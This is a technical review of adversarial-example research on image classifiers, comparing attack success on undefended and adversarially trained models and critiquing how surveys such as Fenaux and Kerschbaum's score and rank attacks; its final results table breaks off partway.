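# How attack results on undefended image classifiers compare with results on defended ones

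## Attacks, defences and the scores used to compare them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for deep neural networks since about 2013. An attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration, and a defence is a change to the classifier that makes one harder to find.

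Many papers on attacks report results only for undefended models, which are classifiers trained in the ordinary way with nothing added to resist attack. Most attacks succeed against such models most of the time. Attacks are much less successful against defended models, which have been trained or modified to resist them. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) compared published results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that the best attack on defended models scored lower than the worst attack on undefended ones. How much this comparison shows depends on what each study allows the attacker to do and how it counts a success.

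### The perturbation and its budget

A classifier f receives an image x as a list of pixel values and computes one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, a successful adversarial perturbation is a list of changes δ, one for each pixel value, such that

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ.

The first condition requires a wrong answer on the altered image. The second requires that the change belong to Δ, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, gives this definition. The changes must be limited because an attacker could otherwise paint a cat over the dog, which would make "cat" the right answer.

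The most common limit, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, allows the attacker to change every pixel value at once, but none by more than ε, which is called the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and a much higher resolution, the usual budget is 4/255. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

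Tests of attacks across several models have often used 16/255 instead of these budgets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to this practice in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. At 16/255 the distortion may spoil the picture for many models at once, so a high score need not mean that the attack has found a weakness the models share. Their main tests use 4/255. An error rate at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at another, even for the same attack and model.

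### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the parameters of the target model, the one the attacker wants to fool. From these, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the model does on an image, and its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every value once in that direction, by the full budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

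A query attack uses only the target model's outputs for the images it submits. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides these attacks into score-based attacks, which receive the model's score for every class, and decision-based attacks, which receive only the final label. Scores help because they show whether a change to the image has brought the model closer to a mistake, even when the label stays the same.

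A transfer attack uses neither the target's parameters nor its answers. The attacker prepares the image on a surrogate model, usually by white-box methods, and sends the finished image to the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this the most realistic of the threats. Companies normally keep their parameters secret and can limit queries, but a transfer attack needs only one submission. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested a hybrid attack called BASES, which prepares images on several surrogates and uses the target's answers to decide how much weight each surrogate gets.

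More access should never hurt an attacker, since a white-box attacker can ignore the model's parameters and just send queries. But a specific white-box attack can still do badly, for example because its step size does not suit the model. Many published defences looked strong for reasons like this until someone tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. A third white-box attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a query attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier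 ones. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models, and for 13 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was more than ten percentage points lower than the original papers had reported. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as one that finds every weakness.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and offers many of the defended models for download, so that other researchers can attack the same ones. It excludes models that have random components, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness. Results on RobustBench models therefore cover only a selected group of defences, most of which rely on adversarial training.

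### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training means training a model on images that are under attack during the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss, and E is the average over images and their correct labels. The inner part is an attack that finds, for each training image, the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, PGD attacks a batch of images using the current parameters, the training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that attacked batch, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the new parameters. If the loss were small for every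 permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the training does not prove that the finished model is safe. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest attacks they tried.

Defending a classifier usually raises its benign error, the share of unattacked images that it gets wrong. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so benign error rose from 4.8% to 12.7%.

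Defended models still classify unaltered images less accurately than undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar architecture, but the average loss hardly changes (7.9 points) when only exact matches count. The best models do better than average on both unaltered and attacked images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

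*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an artificial example in which training a model against attacks has to make it less accurate on unaltered inputs. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and one feature of the input is itself +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The other features are noisy, and each leans only slightly towards the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and its sign matches the class more than 99% of the time.

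An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class. Their mean is then 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on it is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same budget is too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that has to withstand the attack must rely on that feature and accept a benign error of 5%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unattacked inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

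This shows that the conflict can exist, but not whether photographs resemble the example. Other explanations attribute the conflict less to the data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, describe a widely held view that a model which must give one answer throughout the neighbourhood of every training image learns a more complicated boundary between classes, and that this boundary suits new images less well. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* constructs a case in which one classifier could achieve the best possible accuracy on both attacked and unattacked inputs, yet adversarial training on a limited sample still does worse on unattacked inputs. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) records the opinion that the trade-off may come from current training methods rather than being inherent. The question is still open, and *Sparse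 Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several of these explanations without choosing among them. For a comparison of attacks, the cause matters less than the fact that a defended model usually makes more mistakes even before it is attacked.

### Counting successes

Error under attack is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, including those it would get wrong without the attack. Added error is error under attack minus benign error (the error rate without an attack), in percentage points. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so papers report the share classified correctly under the attacks tested. The true figure may be lower, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

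"Attack success rate" has two meanings. Some studies count every wrong answer, so the rate equals error under attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define it this way, as do Wang, Ge and colleagues. Other studies count only changed answers. Djilani and colleagues count every image for which the attack changes the model's answer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses a stricter measure, limited to images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

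An example with invented figures shows how much these measures can differ. An attacker uses one attack against an undefended model and a defended model, on the same 1,000 images. Before the attack, the undefended model labels 50 images wrongly. The attack makes 900 of its 950 correct labels wrong and changes 30 of the 50 wrong labels to different wrong ones. The defended model labels 120 images wrongly before the attack. The attack makes 44 of its 880 correct labels wrong and changes 10 of the 120 wrong labels to different wrong ones.

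| Measure | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign error | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Error under attack | 95.0% | 16.4% |
| Added error | 90.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Robust accuracy, judged by this attack alone | 5.0% | 83.6% |
| Attack success rate, every wrong answer | 95.0% | 16.4% |
| Attack success rate, changed answers among all images | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Attack success rate, changed answers among images correct at the start | 94.7% | 5.0% |

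The defended model holds up much better by every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. By error under attack, the attack does about six times as well against the undefended model. By added error, it does about twenty times as well. Most of the defended model's 16.4% error under attack consists of mistakes that the attack did not cause. If every wrong answer counts, an "attack" that left every image untouched would score 12% against the defended model and only 5% against the undefended one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum criticise error under attack because it overstates the success of attacks on models that were already performing poorly.

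Published results appear to show the same effect. In their review of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues prepared images on one undefended network at a budget of 16/255 and counted every wrong answer towards an attack's score. I-FGSM, a basic attack that repeats the FGSM step, scored 36.5% on VGG-16, another undefended network, and 39.7% on an adversarially trained model. RAP, a far stronger attack, scored 87.8% on VGG-16 but 42.9% on the adversarially trained model. The defended model probably gets a good share of these images wrong without any attack, with both attacks adding little to that, which would explain why even the weak attack scored higher on it than on VGG-16.

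Counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack removes this problem but introduces a smaller one. The two models in the invented example have 950 and 880 such images, and the extra images may be unusually easy or hard to attack. In their work on shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the images that all the compared systems classify correctly before the attack. Another solution is to report both error under attack and added error, as Fenaux and colleagues do, calling the first "accuracy degradation". This is useful because their CIFAR-10 models differ in benign error about as much as the invented ones do, with an average of 5.98% for the undefended models and 12.28% for the defended ones.

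### Two senses of "transfer"

An attack image transfers if it was prepared on one model and fools another. People also say that a research finding transfers when it holds for a second kind of model as well as the first. The two meanings are easy to confuse because many of the relevant studies used transfer attacks to test whether findings transfer. A white-box attack involves no second model, but one can still ask whether its results on undefended models are informative about defended ones. It is clearer to use "transfer" only for images and to say that a finding "carries over".

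Both the success rates of attacks and their ranking may differ between undefended and defended models. Suppose attack A causes 95% error on an undefended model and attack B causes 80%. On a defended model with a benign error of 12%, A might cause 16% and B 14%. Both attacks are then much less successful, but A is still the stronger one, so a researcher could still use the undefended results to choose between them. If instead A causes 14% and B 16%, the undefended results would lead the researcher to test the defence with the weaker attack, and so to overrate the defence.

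The choice of measure can greatly change the apparent drop in level, as the invented example shows. However, choosing between error under attack and added error cannot change the order of two attacks on a single model, because the benign error is the same for both and subtracting it lowers both scores equally. The order can still change by chance. When a defence limits all the attacks to a few points above the benign error, a lead of one or two points on a test of 1,000 images may disappear with a different sample.

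## A survey in which the two ranges of scores did not meet

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey, published in February 2024, is mainly about what attackers know, and its comparison of defended and undefended models is a side result. They argue that papers describe attackers' knowledge too loosely for anyone to compare their results, and they sort that knowledge into four categories: the target model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. Fenaux's thesis, *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, which Kerschbaum supervised, presents the same framework. Its main conclusions concern the value of information about the target and the possibility that transfer attacks are easier than people had thought.

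Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, concentrating on work from 2022 onwards, and narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance. The numerical comparison uses attacks from nine of the 20. It covers only attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet that make small changes to the image and count any wrong label as a success. None of the papers gave the attacker information about the defence, so the comparison contains no adaptive attacks.

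All the results come from tables in the papers that introduced the attacks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared attacks on models from the same public source where possible, and otherwise on models of the same architecture. If a paper did not report benign error, they took a figure from another paper and marked the result as unreliable. This approach covers many attacks without rerunning them, but two attacks may differ in budget, target and access all at once.

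### A score built from squares

Let a be the error under attack and b the benign error, both written as fractions between 0 and 1. To avoid rewarding attacks on models that were already weak, Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a relative performance score:

a² − b².

It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when a model makes fewer mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals. They prefer it to the simpler a − b because they believe it reflects the trade-offs of attack and defence more fairly.

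However, the score partly brings back the problem it was meant to solve. It factors as

a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b).

The first factor is the added error. The second grows with benign error, so if two attacks add the same amount of error, the one against the model with the higher benign error gets the higher score. Suppose each attack adds 30 percentage points. Against a model with a benign error of 5%, the score is 0.35² − 0.05² = 0.12. Against a model with a benign error of 15%, it is 0.45² − 0.15² = 0.18, which is 50% higher. For a fixed error under attack, a higher benign error lowers the score, which is presumably the purpose of subtracting b², but the subtraction is too small to make the two scores equal.

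Squaring also gives more weight to increases in error when the error is already high. Raising a model's error from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the score, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. An attack that makes a flawless model wrong half the time scores 0.25. Attacks on undefended models mostly score near the top of the scale and attacks on defended models nearer the middle, so the gap looks larger in this score than in added error.

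Another option is the share of correct answers that the attack makes wrong, (a − b)/(1 − b). This assumes that images the model got wrong before the attack stay wrong, which is reasonable because an attacker can leave them unchanged. In the example above, the shares for the two attacks are 32% and 35%, so benign error still affects the result, but much less.

### Where the CIFAR-10 ranges come from

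On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and Kerschbaum report scores from 0.219 to 0.994 for attacks on undefended models, and from 0.023 to 0.163 for attacks on defended ones. The lowest score on undefended models is higher than the highest score on defended ones, which is the basis for their claim about the best and worst attacks. These four scores come from three attacks.

The score of 0.219 is for BIA, the attack introduced in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The paper takes on an unusually hard version of the transfer attack. The attacker knows only ImageNet and ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and has to fool classifiers for other collections of images without seeing their training data or sending them queries. BIA is a neural network, a generator that alters an image in one pass. During training, an ImageNet classifier serves as the surrogate, and the generator is adjusted so that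 the surrogate's internal features, partway through the network, differ more between the original and altered images. Classifiers for other collections probably use similar features at this depth, so the altered images should fool them too.

One variant also randomly shifts and rescales pixel values during training to imitate image collections with different brightness and contrast. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, this variant reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.78% to 52.81% at a budget of 10/255. The score is therefore 0.4719² − 0.0622² = 0.219. On ImageNet, where the attacker did have the training data, Fenaux and Kerschbaum give BIA's transfer attack an average score of 0.811. The CIFAR-10 score is probably low more because the attacker lacked the training data than because the target was strong.

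SSAH produced both the highest undefended score, 0.994, and the lowest defended one, 0.023. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced this white-box attack, which aims to make changes that people cannot see. The attack computes the target network's internal representation of each image in a batch, then alters an image so that its representation moves away from the original's and towards that of the least similar image in the batch. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the low-frequency part of the picture, meaning its broad shapes and smooth areas, which pushes the alterations into edges and fine texture.

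SSAH succeeded on 99.94% of images against an undefended ResNet-20 that had a 7.4% error rate on unattacked images. The survey uses 99.96%, which is the result for a version of SSAH without the frequency penalty, but the difference hardly affects the score. The defended model was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a model for giving different answers to an image and its attacked version. SSAH raised this model's error only from 15.08% to 21.32%.

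Luo and colleagues mention earlier findings that low-frequency changes are especially effective against defended models, but say they chose high frequencies because these are harder to see. They therefore knowingly gave up an advantage against defences in the attack that scored 0.023. Their attack also reduced the accuracy of a second defended model, trained with feature scattering, from 89.98% to 60.43%. The survey omits this result, which would score 0.147.

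The remaining endpoint, 0.163, comes from A³, or Adaptive Auto Attack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced this white-box attack to test defended models. Like many earlier attacks, it runs PGD several times from different starting points, but it chooses those points less randomly. An earlier method found them by pushing the model's class scores in random directions. Liu and colleagues recorded which directions had led to successful attacks on 11 defended models and found a consistent bias that differed from model to model. A³ therefore uses its first round to learn the target model's bias and picks later starting points to match.

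A³ also stops attacking difficult images. Before each new round, it ranks the remaining images by loss and drops the least promising, discarding a larger share each time, so that more steps go to images the model might still misclassify. Every defended model it was tried on had lower accuracy under A³ than under AutoAttack, but by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

### The two other attacks on defended models

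Two more attacks have results on defended CIFAR-10 models. ACG, the Auto Conjugate Gradient attack, is another white-box attack, introduced by Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. Basic PGD follows the current gradient at each step. ACG mixes in the previous direction of travel:

s_k = g_k + β_k · s_(k−1).

Here g_k is the gradient at step k, s_k is the new direction, and β_k is a weight computed from how the gradient has changed since the last step. The attack moves each pixel value according to the sign of s_k and then brings the image back within the budget. This widens the search, which helps when the loss has many separate peaks.

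Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG on 64 RobustBench models, 42 of them for CIFAR-10. ACG beat the version of PGD used in AutoAttack on all but one model, but the margins were small. On the 17 models for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, ACG ranged from 0.21 percentage points worse than PGD to 1.01 points better.

AEG, short for Adversarial Example Games, is a transfer attack by Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*. Like BIA it trains a generator, but it trains a classifier f against the generator g at the same time:

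max over g of min over f of E[ L(f(g(x)), y) ].

The generator learns to alter images so as to maximize the classifier's loss L, and the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. In practice the classifier also has to do well on unaltered images, so that it stays similar to a real target. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker discards the classifier and keeps the generator, which has trained against a model that was learning to resist it. Bose and colleagues report that their attacks were most effective when they gave the classifier further adversarial training.

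The table below gives the survey's CIFAR-10 averages, along with the added error and the share of overturned answers calculated from them. Pixle is a query attack that rearranges pixels. Its benign error comes from a model of the same architecture in another paper.

| Attack | Benign error | Error under attack | Added error (points) | Correct answers overturned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
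| **Undefended models** | | | | | |
| SSAH | 7.4% | 99.96% | 92.6 | almost 100% | 0.994 |
| Pixle | 13.1% | 100% | 86.9 | 100% | 0.983 |
| AEG | 10.4% | 92.6% | 82.2 | 92% | 0.848 |
| BIA | 6.2% | 47.2% | 41.0 | 44% | 0.219 |
| **Defended models** | | | | | |
| AEG | 15.8% | 42.5% | 26.8 | 32% | 0.167 |
| A³ | 12.5% | 42.1% | 29.6 | 34% | 0.163 |
| ACG | 12.5% | 41.7% | 29.2 | 33% | 0.160 |
| SSAH | 15.1% | 21.3% | 6.2 | 7% | 0.023 |

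AEG has the highest score on defended models, although A³ and ACG both added more errors. AEG's targets had a higher benign error, which biased its score upward, as the factored formula predicts.

### Recomputing the claim

The highest defended average in this table is 0.167, not the 0.163 that Fenaux and Kerschbaum give as the best. The difference probably comes from a misprint in their summary table, which lists AEG's defended score as 0.162, just behind A³. Their detailed results and discussion both give 0.167. They also print AEG's average error on defended models as 47.52%, but the errors on the five models were 52.2%, 49.9%, 41.4%, 47.5% and 21.6%, which average 42.52%. Correcting both figures still leaves the two ranges of scores separate, since 0.167 is below 0.219.

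The lowest undefended average, from BIA, is much less certain. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the BIA result unreliable because the target was a custom model. They inferred that the model was undefended from its benign error, which was closer to that of undefended models than to that of defended ones. Without BIA, the lowest undefended average is AEG's 0.848, and the gap is much wider.

But one could also argue for a lower figure, because 0.219 is the best of 12 results. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of BIA with four surrogates each. The worst result left the classifier with 72.02% accuracy, a score of 0.074. The 12 scores average 0.149, which is lower than the average scores of AEG, A³ and ACG against defended classifiers.

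Another difficulty is that the survey counts only the attack each paper proposes, and authors rarely propose one that loses to its competitors. Bose and colleagues also tested older transfer attacks on the same undefended CIFAR-10 models. One of them, TID, raised the average error only from 10.4% to 20.8% when prepared on a ResNet-18, which is a score of 0.034. If the survey counted every published result, its lowest score on undefended models would be far below what the better attacks achieved on defended ones.

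Results for individual models also overlap. AEG scored 0.244 against a defended ResNet-18 and 0.232 against a defended Wide ResNet, both above BIA's 0.219. However, this overlap comes from the score. AEG added 35.4 and 37.1 points of error to those two models, less than the 41.0 that BIA added to its undefended target. It turned about 42.5% of each model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 43.7% for BIA. For the defended models in the survey, the original claim holds better by added error than by the score it was based on.

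It does not hold for defended models in general. The A³ average in the survey covers 12 models, chosen because ACG had been tested on them too. That is sensible for comparing A³ with ACG, but Liu and colleagues attacked 35 defended CIFAR-10 models. The average score over the 35 is 0.232, which is higher than BIA's, and ten of the models score above 0.219. One model kept an accuracy of only 0.89% and so scored 0.974, about the same as an undefended model. Without it, the average falls to 0.210.

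The average added error across all 35 models is 35.6 points, still below BIA's 41.0, though eight of the models exceeded 41.0. Whether these eight are counterexamples depends on what "defended" means. They are defended in the ordinary sense, because their designers trained them to resist attack, but some of the defences evidently did not work very well.

Comparing the worst case on one side with the best case on the other is always fragile like this, because a single weak attack or failed defence can invalidate the conclusion. A more modest claim still holds: on ordinary CIFAR-10 models, the newly proposed attacks that had either CIFAR-10 images or access to the target overturned more than 90% of correct answers, while on a typical adversarially trained model, the strongest attacks in the survey overturned about a third.

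### ImageNet

Only one attack in the survey, ACG, has usable results on defended ImageNet models. Its average error over five models is 68.5%, and its average score is 0.314. A query attack called MASSA was also tested on defended models, but the perturbation was limited in a different way and benign error was not reported. Average scores on undefended models run from 0.497, for a transfer attack called LGV, to 0.916, for MASSA. The two ranges are therefore separate here as well, although the defended range is a single value.

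Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that white-box attacks mostly break defended ImageNet models. However, the five models had an average benign error of 39.3%, so more than half of their 68.5% error under attack was there without any attack. The attack added 29.2 points. ACG added the same amount on the defended CIFAR-10 models, where it scored 0.160. The score on ImageNet was nearly twice as high because the models there were much less accurate to begin with.

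Still, the paper's interpretation has some merit. A model that starts with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose, so the share lost also matters. ACG overturned about 48% of the correct answers on ImageNet, compared with 33% on CIFAR-10. By this measure the defended ImageNet models held up less well, though "mostly broken" seems too strong for models that kept about half of their correct answers.

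Individual results overlap on ImageNet too, even when measured by the error each attack added. LGV's images raised the error of an undefended Inception-v3 network by 21.6 points, from about 23.8% to 45.4%, while ACG added at least 27 points to the error of each of its five defended models. But LGV had no access to the network it attacked, whereas ACG had the full parameters of its targets. The overlap suggests that denying access can sometimes protect a model about as much as adversarial training does, not that the defended models were easier to attack under equal conditions.

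The attackers also differed in how much they could change an image. BIA and the transfer version of SSAH both had a budget of 10/255, but a transfer attack called ATA could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum could not find a stated budget for LGV. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven.

The success rates did not always mean the same thing either. The survey treats each one as an error rate, but Luo and colleagues report a success rate of 10.2% for random noise against an ImageNet VGG-16. Such a network gets nearly 30% of unaltered images wrong, so Luo and colleagues must have counted changed answers or left out images that were wrong from the start. The way success is counted makes almost no difference for an attack that succeeds 99.96% of the time, but it matters a good deal for a weak one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum set aside SSAH's 19.14% transfer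 result on the same network, for which they had no benign error.

### One attack on both kinds of model

Two of the attacks have CIFAR-10 results on both undefended and defended models, and these are better evidence than the endpoints of the ranges. BIA's 0.219 and A³'s 0.163 differ in the attack, the attacker's access, the budget and the target, any of which could explain the gap. AEG's scores of 0.848 and 0.167 come from a single paper that kept the attack, dataset and budget the same.

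AEG's results also allow a closer comparison than the survey makes, because four of the five defended models have the same architectures as four of the undefended ones (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3). Bose and colleagues defended these four with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on attack images made using other networks. They tested AEG alongside four older transfer attacks. MI is an iterated gradient attack with momentum, and the other three build on it. DI transforms the image at random before each step, TID adds a smoothing filter to DI, and SGM changes how the gradient passes through the surrogate's layers. The table gives averages over the four architectures, using a ResNet-18 surrogate for the undefended models.

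| Attack | Error, undefended | Added error, undefended | Error, defended | Added error, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.3% | – | 16.5% | – |
| MI | 69.5% | 59.3 | 19.0% | 2.5 |
| DI | 84.3% | 74.0 | 26.8% | 10.3 |
| SGM | 72.1% | 61.8 | 23.8% | 7.4 |
| TID | 20.7% | 10.4 | 30.9% | 14.4 |
| AEG | 89.7% | 79.5 | 47.8% | 31.3 |

Four of the five attacks lost most of their effect on the defended models. MI added 59 points on the undefended models but only between two and three on the defended ones, and on the defended DenseNet-121 its images produced slightly fewer errors than the originals. The fifth attack, TID, was weak everywhere but did slightly better on the defended models. If anything, the attackers should have had an advantage against the defended models, because they generally knew those models' architectures and could choose matching surrogates.

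Bose and colleagues trained only one defended model for each architecture because training takes so much computation. Some of the differences between architectures could therefore be due to chance variation in training. The results also depend on the defence. Their fifth defended model was the PGD-trained one from Mądry and colleagues, and AEG raised its error only from 12.9% to 21.6%. White-box attacks had earlier raised that model's error to 54%.

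This also weakens Fenaux and Kerschbaum's conclusion that AEG, a transfer attack, does about as well on defended models as the white-box attacks A³ and ACG. Their average scores were 0.167, 0.163 and 0.160 respectively. But four of AEG's five targets used ensemble adversarial training, and none of those four is among the 12 models in the A³ and ACG averages. On the one target with ordinary adversarial training, AEG scored 0.030. The averages may therefore be similar because of the choice of targets, and they are not good evidence that transfer attacks match white-box attacks on the same defence.

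SSAH's fall from 0.994 to 0.023 is the largest in the survey, and it also comes from a single paper with white-box access to both models. However, the undefended model was a small ResNet-20 and the defended one a much larger Wide ResNet, so they differed in more than training. The drop also depends heavily on SSAH itself. A³ attacked what appears to be the same TRADES model, with the same benign error and almost the same budget, and raised its error to 46.99%, compared with 21.32% for SSAH. Testing one attack on both kinds of model shows how much a defence hinders that attack, and an attack poorly suited to defended models will make the defence look stronger than it is.

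Results on the same TRADES model support Fenaux and Kerschbaum's recommendation from their survey well. On the undefended ResNet-20, Luo and colleagues recorded a 100% success rate for both AutoAttack and C&W, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that works, so those results gave no basis for choosing between the two. On the TRADES model, C&W raised the error by 3.7 points in their tests, while AutoAttack raised it by 31.8 points in those of Liu and colleagues. Tests on undefended models can still measure how visible or how fast an attack is, and visibility was the main concern behind SSAH. But Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider results on undefended models alone meaningless as a measure of an attack's strength, and they write that papers which report nothing else "bring little to the field as a whole". Only four of the papers they compared had tested defended CIFAR-10 models, and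 in 2025 they and Srinivasa published an experiment that ran attacks on both undefended and defended models.

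## Thirteen attacks on the same network with and without adversarial training

The survey combined results from papers that used different models, budgets and kinds of access. Later the same year, Djilani and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison for *RobustBlack*. They ran the same thirteen attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. Nine of the attacks were transfer attacks and four were query attacks, so the attacker never had the target's parameters.

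Djilani and colleagues objected that researchers had mostly tested such attacks on undefended or weakly defended models. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, is an example. It covered 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in 14,950 tests, each of one attack on one target in one setting. For transfer attacks on ImageNet, it used 14 undefended targets but only three adversarially trained ones, and it scored each attack by its average success over all the targets.

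An average like this contains very little information about defended models. Suppose two attacks both succeed on 90% of images against every undefended target, but the first succeeds on 2% against the defended targets and the second on 10%. Their averages over the 17 targets are almost equal, at 74.5% and 75.9%, although the second attack succeeds five times as often against defended targets. Zheng and colleagues also examined defences separately and found that attack images transfer better between models trained in the same way, which is a reason to expect attacks prepared on undefended surrogates to do badly on defended targets.

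### How the attacks work

Eight of the nine transfer attacks are versions of the iterated gradient attack with momentum (MI). They take ten steps on a surrogate model and differ mainly in how they keep the alteration from depending too much on that model. DI resizes the image at random, TI smooths the gradient, and VMI and VNI also use gradients from nearby points. Admix blends in a little of other images, and GHOST randomly varies the strength of some of the surrogate's internal connections. The ninth attack, UAP, is much cruder because it adds the same precomputed pattern to every image.

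LGV, the remaining gradient attack, uses a collection of surrogates instead of one. It trains an already trained network for five more passes through the data, at a learning rate high enough to keep the parameters from settling. It saves eight copies per pass, 40 in all, and computes the attack's gradients on these copies. An alteration that depends on a peculiarity of one copy will usually fail on the others, so alterations that work on many copies are more likely to work on an unknown target.

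Square Attack, the query attack included in AutoAttack, needs no surrogate. It chooses a square at a random position in the image, shifts the colours inside it up or down by the full budget, and sends the result to the target, which returns a score for every class. The attack keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and otherwise tries another square. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. Djilani and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image, and the same number for SignFlip, which receives only the target's final label and searches by reversing the direction of randomly chosen pixel changes.

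The other two query attacks are hybrids that also use undefended surrogates. TREMBA first trains a generator that compresses an image into a short code and turns the code into an alteration that fools a surrogate. It then searches for a code that works on the target. In each round, it sends the target images made from 20 random variations of the current code and uses the resulting scores to move the code in a direction more likely to fool the target. It runs for up to 200 rounds, or about 4,000 queries. Searching among short codes is much easier than searching among all possible changes to more than 100,000 pixel values, provided that the generator can produce alterations that fool the target.

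BASES, the hybrid that adjusts the weights of its surrogates, gets far less information from the target. It uses ten surrogates, prepares each image with ten steps of PGD, and adjusts the weights only 20 times.

### Results on the two networks

Every attack did much worse on the defended network. Square did best there, succeeding on 16.06% of the images, compared with 79.04% on the undefended network. The table gives the success rates of the eleven attacks that use surrogates, at the main budget and at four times that budget.

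| Attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Defended, 4/255 | Undefended, 16/255 | Defended, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer attacks** | | | | |
| UAP | 8.89% | 0.98% | 70.78% | 9.93% |
| TI | 43.59% | 2.30% | 83.53% | 15.61% |
| MI | 57.77% | 1.53% | 88.79% | 10.52% |
| GHOST | 64.53% | 1.68% | 94.40% | 11.27% |
| VMI | 66.79% | 1.66% | 94.79% | 12.74% |
| VNI | 68.00% | 1.85% | 96.94% | 13.21% |
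| DI | 71.31% | 1.94% | 94.55% | 12.11% |
| Admix | 77.90% | 2.54% | 98.28% | 14.24% |
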